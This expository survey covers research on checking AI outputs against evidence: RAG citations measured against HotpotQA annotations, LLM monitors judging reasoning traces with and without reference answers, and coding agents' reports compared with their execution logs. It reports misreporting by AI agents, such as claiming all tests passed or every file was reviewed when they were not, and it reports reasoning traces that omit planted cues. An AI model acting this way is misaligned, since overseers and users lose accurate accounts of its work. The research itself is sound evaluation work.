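A rationale marks words within one text. Some questions need facts from two texts, and several collections of such questions record which sentences a person needed from each text. Many language models now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they answer from passages supplied by a search, and they cite those passages by number. These citations are a readout that researchers can compare with the recorded sentences.

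*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 such questions. Online workers saw the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that needs both, and marked the sentences they had used. Earlier collections gave only the answers, so researchers could not use them to train or test a system's choice of evidence. Yang and colleagues wanted the marks for both purposes, and the collection is public, so recent language models may have learned from the marks, as with ERASER.

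The overlap score is an F1 score over sentences. Workers agreed less about the sentences than about the answers. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the original workers' answers scored 91.4 out of 100 against those of other workers, but 82.6 when the score also counted the marked sentences. The chance baseline should account for sentence position. According to *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021), 60% of the marked sentences are the first in their paragraph, so a system that has found the two right paragraphs can find most of the marked sentences by choosing the first sentence of each, without reading the question.

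### A right answer with one citation missing

One HotpotQA question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out, and the answer is Malfunkshun. Passage A, about a Malfunkshun album, names the band and says that its singer, Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", died in 1990. Passage B, about Mother Love Bone, adds that Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple*. An annotator marked sentences in both passages.

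Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and cites only passage A. Counting whole passages, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

The score doesn't show why the second citation is missing. The model may have remembered Wood's bands from its training and cited A because the answer appears there. It may have taken a shortcut, since A describes a member of Mother Love Bone who died, and a model that assumes the band lost only one member doesn't need B. The annotation may be incomplete. HotpotQA's standard test adds eight passages that a search matched to the question, but the workers marked only the original two, so an unmarked biography of Wood could contain everything needed to answer the question. The model may also have used both passages and cited only one.

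Editing the passages can separate these explanations, at least in simple cases:

| Explanation | Delete B | Delete A and B | Replace "Malfunkshun" with an invented name in every passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Shortcut within A | Same answer | Different answer | Invented name |
| Unmarked third passage | Same answer | Same answer | Invented name |
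| Both passages used, one cited | Different answer | Different answer | Invented name |

### Answers reached without connecting the facts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, used HotpotQA's marks to measure how often models could answer without connecting the two marked paragraphs. They gave a model each question twice, leaving out a different one of these paragraphs each time, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. A right answer therefore could not have come from combining the two paragraphs.

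XLNet, a large language model of the time, had an F1 score of 71.9 for its answers on HotpotQA, and it lost 17.5 points when it never saw the two paragraphs together. A much simpler network lost about as many, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from getting better at answering without connecting the paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that remembers one fact and correctly connects it to the other.

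They relied on the marks for whole paragraphs because they found the sentence marks too noisy. Some sentence marks are plainly wrong. For example, *XHotpotQA* (2026) reports a record that marks sentence 902 of a five-sentence paragraph.

Current models depend on the marked evidence even less than one might expect. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, deleted the marked evidence for one step of a question at a time. For the $N$ questions that a model answered correctly at first, they computed

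$$\text{necessity rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{deletions after which answer } i \text{ is wrong}}{\text{deletions tried on question } i}.$$

On 300 HotpotQA questions, the average for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max was only 16.6%. Deleting a similar amount of unmarked text barely changed their accuracy (81.5%, compared with 81.2% for the full text), so the small effect came from the evidence.

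Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 questions from a similar collection, MuSiQue. They gave people and places invented names and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. So memory and shortcuts together probably explain most of the low rate on the original questions, but the rebuilding changed both at once.

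Memory can also help a model without supplying the whole answer. *MemoReason* (2026) finds that models do worse when fictitious names replace the real ones in a document, but that their wrong answers are rarely the ones they would have remembered for the real names.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. It is faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the capital of Germany. A model may read "The capital of Germany is Berlin" in a document, answer from it and cite it. Or it may answer from memory, look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the citation with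 the passage cannot distinguish them.

HotpotQA's marks are closer to a test of correctness. A marked passage should support part of the answer, but an unmarked one may support it too. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reports a direct comparison on 6,808 HotpotQA questions. The language model Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% correctly but cited all the required documents and no others in only 0.1% of cases. The 0.1% figure is probably too low, because the scoring missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1".

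They also examined what makes the model cite a document. In simpler tests with a single document, they asked the same question in two runs, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one, and copied the model's internal signals from each run into the other. Changing the signals where the question repeats a name from the relevant document was enough to restore or remove the citation. They infer that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with answering. If so, a correct citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate.

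### Planting a statement in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from sources. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied a short cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again. A model that cites the passage it used should not cite one that merely contains these words.

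When the words were in a random passage, the model cited that passage for the statement in 12% of cases. The figure was 55% for passages the model had cited for something else in its first answer, and 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer.

The abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measures only how often a copied phrase leads to a citation when the researchers place it where that is most likely. The original citation may have been faithful, and 57% is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

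### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still among the sources.

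Their control repeats each run without the planted words, to find out how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

For passages that the first answer didn't cite, the second term is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, with the settings used, always gives the same output for the same input. For random passages, the second term was 0.2%.

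Khan and Bhuyan's control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The researchers chose these passages for being cited, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without the planted words is 100%. With the planted words it is between 79% and 90%, which on its own would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. The control therefore shows a serious error in one way of scoring but leaves their main result unchanged.

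The table shows how often the citation moved to a previously uncited passage. The last three columns are for models that other teams trained from Qwen2.5-7B to search for information, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

| Questions | Source of passages | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
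| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results for Qwen2.5-7B as roughly one citation in seven. That figure fits two of the three collections, but pooling all three gives 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

Training on right answers didn't measurably improve the citations, as one would expect, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited. The only statistically clear difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it would probably have detected a halving of the rate on Natural Questions but not a cut of a fifth. The three search models had also learned to run their own searches, but in this test all the models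 had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the moved citations. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and after the edit the cartoon summary contains the words of the claim, so the models may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

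### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

Both figures are for Natural Questions passages that the first answer had not cited. The control can't explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing in this case.

The choice of cases explains part of the gap between 57% and 14%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, whether or not the old statement reappeared. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, and none of the extra cases had been a hit, their 57% would have fallen to between 36% and 40%, which is still well over twice 14%.

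The rest could come from several other differences, including the models themselves. Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them. Its altered passages were ones it had already selected as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage from the search. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace another. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the two figures don't show that smaller or newer models cite more faithfully.

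### Changing a date in every passage

Planted words test what attracts a citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer itself came from the passages or from the model's memory. They changed a number from the model's answer, usually a year, wherever it appeared in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

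Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this definition, depending on the model. Four of the six models cited sources for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims that followed the passages. One model dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952.

The rate depends on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it changed by more than a century. The smaller change is the better test because rejecting an absurd date is often good judgement. An early version of the experiment left the dates in the passages' titles unchanged, which raised this model's rate from 8.2% to 18.7%.

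A model that follows an edited passage may still be able to produce the original answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. With the original passages, memory and text would give the same number, so the experiment can't determine which one the model relied on. The last column of the table for the Malfunkshun question has the same weakness.

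Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to cite passages that agree with its answer. That tendency would defeat such a check on ordinary passages, but here the edits had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passages could not agree with the answer. The checks apparently also missed a changed date.

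### What the marks add to an intervention test

The marks are still useful for choosing what to edit when an intervention test is available. Tao and colleagues could compare deleting needed evidence with deleting other text only because someone had recorded which text was needed. ERASER's erasure scores are instead computed by removing whatever the readout selects.

The marks can also show that a model skipped a passage it needed. Planted words and changed dates can't show this, because they test only statements the model has made. In the Malfunkshun example, an intervention might establish that the answer depends on passage A alone. The marks in passage B then give a reason to ask whether A was enough. It nearly was, but a model that skips the second passage in the same way will be wrong whenever a band has lost two members.

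Some collections mark source passages but don't score models against those marks. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded supporting sentences for questions whose answers change as a long text progresses, but graded only the answers.

The marks are least useful when several sources support the same answer. A model that cites an unmarked but equally good source loses points, and *Cite Pretrain* (2025) warns that comparing citations with a single reference document may underestimate their accuracy. Deleting a passage to test whether the model relied on it fails in the same situation, because the model can take the fact from another passage. When Abbas and colleagues measured how much removing a single passage lowered the probability of a claim, the drop only weakly indicated which claims came from memory, with areas under the curve between 0.54 and 0.67.

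A better test for this case would give each source a different date and check whether the model cites the source whose date it repeats. This would work even if nobody had marked the extra sources. But the sources would then contradict one another, and a capable model may react to the contradiction. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited date, added the one it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong.

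## Reference answers and the reasoning traces of language models

Exam-style benchmarks record the answer to a question rather than marked passages of evidence for it, and some also include a written solution. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of 2,500 hard academic questions, has both an answer and a solution for each question. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, the organisers required exact-match questions to have answers short enough to grade automatically, and all questions to have a detailed solution to verify the answer. They collected the answers and solutions to vet the questions and grade the results, but both might also help to check a model's reasoning.

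The written solutions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard to use as checks on a model's reasoning. A difficult problem can often be solved in several ways, so a sound argument may share few steps with the recorded solution. The solutions also contain more mistakes than the answers do. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted 668 unchanged. Among the remaining mathematics questions, they judged 36.8% of the answers and 65.9% of the solutions invalid. So at least 29% of these questions had an invalid solution but an answer that the reviewers had not judged invalid. Standard scoring ignores the solutions, which may be why so many errors survived.

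The answers are easier to use, but a right answer does not guarantee a sound argument.

### Sixteen faulty answers among 99 questions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how far a reference answer helps in checking an argument. They started with 228 physics questions from HLE and kept the 178 without images. Of these, they kept the 144 that require an exact answer, because a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question. They then removed questions that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, which left 99. They used nine for a pilot study and dropped another 11 during labelling, mostly because the questions were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. This left 79 questions.

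Of the 99 questions, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. HLE's selection process may have let such errors through. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a correct response looks like a failure when the reference answer is wrong. Reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

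Yeadon and colleagues used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 remaining questions. With the original answers, they would have counted correct solutions to those questions as wrong.

### The first false step

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. The models wrote these solutions on request, so the steps may leave out reasoning that came before them.

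HLE has no labels for the steps in such traces, so the team made them for the study. They recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, the first step that contained a false claim. For example, if a problem states that a body falls from height $R$ but step 2 of the trace uses $2R$, the label is step 2, even if a different mistake in step 7 determines the final number. A false claim counts even if the model later corrects it. Abandoning an approach or omitting a derivation does not count as an error.

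Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237 and reconsidered its labels after objections from GPT-5.5, which had written a third of the traces. On the traces that both covered, the two sets of labels agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was a false step in 79.3%. When both marked a false step, they marked the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing the source of each label.

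In the final labels, 130 traces had a right answer and no false step, 24 had a right answer despite a false step, and all 83 with a wrong answer contained a false step. Comparing the final answers with the reference answers therefore identifies 83 of the 107 flawed traces (78%) without anyone reading the arguments. But it can't locate the false step, and it misses all 24 flawed traces with a right answer.

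### Monitors with and without the answer

Some researchers propose overseeing AI systems by having one model read another's reasoning and flag problems. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models on this task, calling them monitors. Each monitor had to decide whether a reasoning trace contained a false step and, if so, identify the first one. It saw the trace under three conditions: without a reference answer, with an answer described as unverified, and with the same answer described as known to be correct. The table gives averages over the eight monitors.

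| Measure | No answer | Unverified answer | Answer known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in detecting flawed traces | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Flawed traces with the first false step named exactly | 26.1% | 29.1% | 37.9% |

The answer seems to make the monitors much better at detecting errors. But a simple rule that flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer does better still. It flags 83 of the 107 flawed traces and none of the 130 clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is

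$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) \approx 0.888.$$

Most of the monitors' improvement came from comparing the trace's answer with the reference answer. When the trace's answer was wrong, seeing the reference answer raised the share of flawed traces they flagged by 30 percentage points. When the trace's answer was right, that share fell from about 52% to 44%. Only 24 flawed traces had right answers, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The monitors' prompt included a warning that a correct answer can follow a false step.

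Seeing the answer did help them locate errors, even after a correction for lucky guesses. It also made them more likely to name a step later than the first false one (34.7% of flawed traces, up from 20.9%), as one would expect if they worked backwards from the wrong conclusion. They did best when they first gave a verdict without the answer and could revise it after seeing the answer, locating the error in 41.8% of flawed traces.

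### Swapping the reference answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept the trace fixed and changed only the reference answer. They left out one monitor because its output varied too much from run to run. They told the other seven that the wrong answers in 82 traces were known to be correct. The monitors flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no reference answer.

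In 177 cases, a monitor identified the exact false step without being given any answer. The monitor stopped flagging the error in only two of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false answer that matched the trace. Fable 5, the most accurate monitor without an answer, flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces in that condition but only 19% when given the matching false answer.

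It is reasonable for a monitor to flag fewer traces when it is told that the answer is right, because only 16% of the traces with a right answer contained a false step, compared with 45% of all traces. But the monitor's verdict is then partly a judgement about the answer, so it is weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

The reverse swap used 50 clean traces. When the monitors received a wrong answer described as correct, they flagged these traces 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step before the conclusion as false, although the labels recorded no false step. A monitor that treats the wrong answer as correct has to conclude that the trace contains an error, and it may then give a specific but mistaken explanation.

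Both situations can arise without an experiment if a benchmark's reference answer is wrong. To find such mistakes with little effort, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examines only the questions on which at most one model matched the reference answer. This revealed two errors among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. But the method can't reveal a wrong reference answer that most models also give, and a monitor that relies on that answer will tend to accept their arguments for it.

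### What the right answers hid

Most false steps in the 24 traces with a right answer did not invalidate the argument for that answer. Eight were in an abandoned approach or were later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that did not affect the requested result. The argument failed in only two traces.

One of these questions asked how putting a mute on a violin's bridge changes a model of the instrument, including whether the last quantity in a group goes up or down. That quantity was a resonance frequency, but the reasoning in the trace was about an amplitude. Both decrease, so the answer, "down", happened to be correct.

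For these models and questions, traces with correct answers seldom contained a failed argument. The true number of such failures may be higher, because the people and models that labeled the traces knew the reference answers and may have been less critical of traces that matched them.

Failed arguments that reach the right answer are too rare here to test graders on, so Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) created their own in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took mathematics problems with reference solutions from existing benchmarks and introduced flaws while keeping the final answer. They removed a necessary fact from some questions and a necessary step from some solutions. In other solutions, they shuffled the steps or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models and 195 people then solved problems and graded solutions.

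| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading a sound solution with a valid answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Grading a flawed solution with an invalid answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading a flawed solution with a valid answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

In the last row, o1, the oldest OpenAI model, scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. The models solved the problems better than people did, but most were worse than people at noticing a bad argument for a valid answer. The comparison is slightly uneven because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones.

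The definition of a flaw also matters. A solution with a missing step counts as flawed here, but under Yeadon and colleagues' rules it would count as clean if every remaining step was true. The models did poorly on missing steps, and people were close to chance. But the prompt explained, with examples, that such solutions should lose marks, so the models still failed to follow the instructions when they were lenient.

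Some individual cases are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution presents the answer, 20 trucks, alongside invented principles, and GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues interpret the grade as excusing a flaw. But the solution also states that 20 plus its double is 60, which is a valid check of the answer, though not a derivation.

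To test whether the answer affected the verdict, they took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final number by one. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. The answer clearly mattered, but this doesn't prove that the models compared it with an answer of their own, because the new number no longer followed from the last step and a grader who read only the steps could have noticed the change.

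### Step labels collected for training

Yeadon and colleagues had to label steps themselves, but some older collections include step labels. The best known is PRM800K, in which people judged individual steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers use its labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution so that training can reward good steps as well as right answers. *GRACE* (2026) notes that reward models trained on mathematics and code do poorly on reasoning about texts, where errors are less clear-cut.

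Researchers also use step labels as tests. In ProcessBench, a model must find the earliest error in a solution or conclude that there is none. If $a$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. Another benchmark, PRMBench, inserts errors into solutions and asks for a verdict on every step, as *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) explains. PRMBench was built from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from that comparison. For those models, the labels are no longer held out.

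Recent results with step labels depend on the type of model and on the labelling rules. On a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, *LSR-Ben* (2026) found that process reward models tend to miss errors, while general language models tend to flag too many. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a verifier on labels that mark the first step without a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During training, the number of cases in which the verifier flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks rose from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of the verifier's gap on ProcessBench to the different rules but has not tested this, and a verifier that had become too quick to flag errors would also flag earlier steps.

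When step labels are used to check how well a model predicts which solutions contain an error, the model should be compared with a baseline that uses only simple features such as length and difficulty, because long solutions to hard problems are more likely to contain an error. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) tested, on 1,000 solutions from PRM800K, whether the content of the problem and solution helps to predict whether an annotator found an error, beyond features such as length, number of steps, subject and difficulty. None of the four statistical tests reached the usual 5% threshold, although one came close (p = 0.068). The labels may still reflect more than length and difficulty, since the numerical summaries of the texts may not have captured the errors.

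### Planted cues

Step labels and reference answers can show that an argument is wrong, but not that the model's reasoning trace faithfully describes how the model produced its answer.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label the faithfulness of reasoning traces directly. The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts relied on signs in the text, most commonly a skipped step. But the text would look the same whether the model worked out the step without writing it down or never worked it out.

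Planted cues avoid this problem because the experimenter controls one of the influences on the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly chose "Mississippian". When the prompt added that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switched to "Hohokam". Chua and Evans kept only cases where the model switched to the suggested option, and had another model judge whether the trace acknowledged that the cue influenced the answer, not just whether it mentioned the cue.

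The table shows how often the traces did so for three reasoning models and for the best of the conventional models.

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek R1 | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
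| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the results show that a trace can leave out something that changed the answer.

A reference solution can't reveal such an omission. In the example, it would show that "Hohokam" is wrong, and a step label could mark the false claim about the Hohokam, but neither would show that the professor's opinion led to the error. If the professor had been right, a model could have adopted the suggestion and written an argument that matched the reference solution at every step. Only a comparison with the run without the cue would show that the model had depended on the professor's suggestion.

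Judging traces by their quality can even favour the less faithful ones. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of traces in which a model had switched to the same answer, but only one trace acknowledged the cue. GPT-4o generally preferred the trace that left the cue out, perhaps because an argument based on a professor's opinion looks weaker than one that seems to be based on facts.

A planted cue tests only one influence, which is artificial. A trace that mentions the cue may still leave out everything else that affected the answer. Between 1% and 5% of answers also changed without any cue, so the cue may not have caused some of the switches, and a trace would be right to omit it in those cases. The test also gives no information when the cue doesn't change the answer. This was true for most questions, since the cues typically changed only 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers.

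## Execution logs and coding agents' reports of their work

Coding agents' reports of their work are easier to check than reasoning traces because they mostly describe actions, whereas nobody can observe the reasoning a trace is meant to describe. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop in which it edits a file or runs a command, reads the result and selects its next action. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out each command and records it.

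Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records an agent leaves. The plan is what the agent said it would do. The log lists every command and edit, usually with the result. The report is the final message to the user, and often the only record the user reads. The model writes the plan and the report and chooses the commands in the log. The results of those commands come from the computer, so they can be used to check the report's claims. Developers keep logs to run and debug the system. A session's log can't have been used to train the model, because it doesn't exist until the agent does the work.

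*Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out what a session log should contain, notes that such a log records what happened but does not establish whether the work succeeded.

### Did all the tests pass?

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix how a program reads dates. The project has 180 automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. The agent's report ends with "All tests pass", and the log contains these entries:

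| Entry | Action | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit the date code | File saved |
| 2 | Run the date tests | 41 passed, 1 failed |
| 3 | Edit the date code | File saved |
| 4 | Run the date tests | 42 passed |
| 5 | Edit the export code | File saved |

The agent did run tests, but agents don't always run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a real session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files.

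But it ran only 42 of the 180 tests, so the log gives no support for the claim about the other 138.

The agent also edited the export code after the last test run, so the 42 passes came from an earlier version of the program. In a real example from *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

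Entry 4 records a clear result, but real logs can be more ambiguous because agents sometimes filter the output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a session in which an agent kept only the summary line of a code checker's output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean." The line shows that the checker ran, but not whether it found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

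In the invented example, the log supports only the narrower report that the 42 date tests passed before the last edit and the other 138 did not run. All 180 might still pass, so the original claim is unsupported but not shown to be false.

Coding agents may rarely claim success on small tasks without running any tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps for which the researcher could read the log automatically. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which agents claimed too much. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent set-ups never reported the job as done after taking a planted shortcut.

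### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested only agents' claims to have reviewed every file they were asked to review. The five tasks included auditing a billing service for security risks, checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning work from 519 documents. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that one model refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

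A program determined from the log which files each agent had opened. A file counted if at least one line found in no other file had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). For these runs, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the report and the lists of opened and unopened files, and sorted the reports into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
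|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claims a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Does not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admits the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and the share ranges from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In their most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but had never opened 85 of them.

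The lenient standard misses some false claims. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs, and its run counted as complete even though only 57% of the lines had reached the model. However, Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates do not apply to coding work in general.

The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), so an honest report didn't indicate a better review, but users could tell from it that the review was incomplete.

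In a second experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents and prohibited the other half from doing so. Delegation raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and they conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But delegation also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, so the share of all reviews with misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5%.

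### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary work instead of set tasks. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded in their own projects. A language model split each report into separate claims. Rules and the same model then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They define omission as the share of actions that no claim matches:

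$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}.$$

The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

That figure is weak evidence about honesty. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. Because each claim can match only one action, a report that makes four claims about a 59-action session has an omission of at least $1 - 4/59 \approx 0.93$, however accurate it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that reports are inevitably shorter than logs.

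They also tested whether reports drift towards the plan. For this they reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. If $\text{LCS}(A,B)$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, then

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

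Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Divergence is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. Repair is $2/2 - 1/2 = 0.5$, and the positive value means the report resembles the plan more closely than it resembles the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was zero, but repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports therefore shifted towards the plan mainly when the agent had departed from it. Errors in the data may explain part of this correlation, because both measures use the same plan and log. If the software mislabels a planned test run in the log, the agent will seem to have skipped it and reported it anyway.

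The six types are also coarse. In the session where the agent only searched the test files, those searches counted as "execute", so the false claim about the tests could match them.

### Unfaithful claims in everyday reports

Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but asked whether the claims were supported. They sampled 500 sessions and took one report of work from each where possible, for a total of 435. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it asserted something identifiable beyond what the records established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of these.

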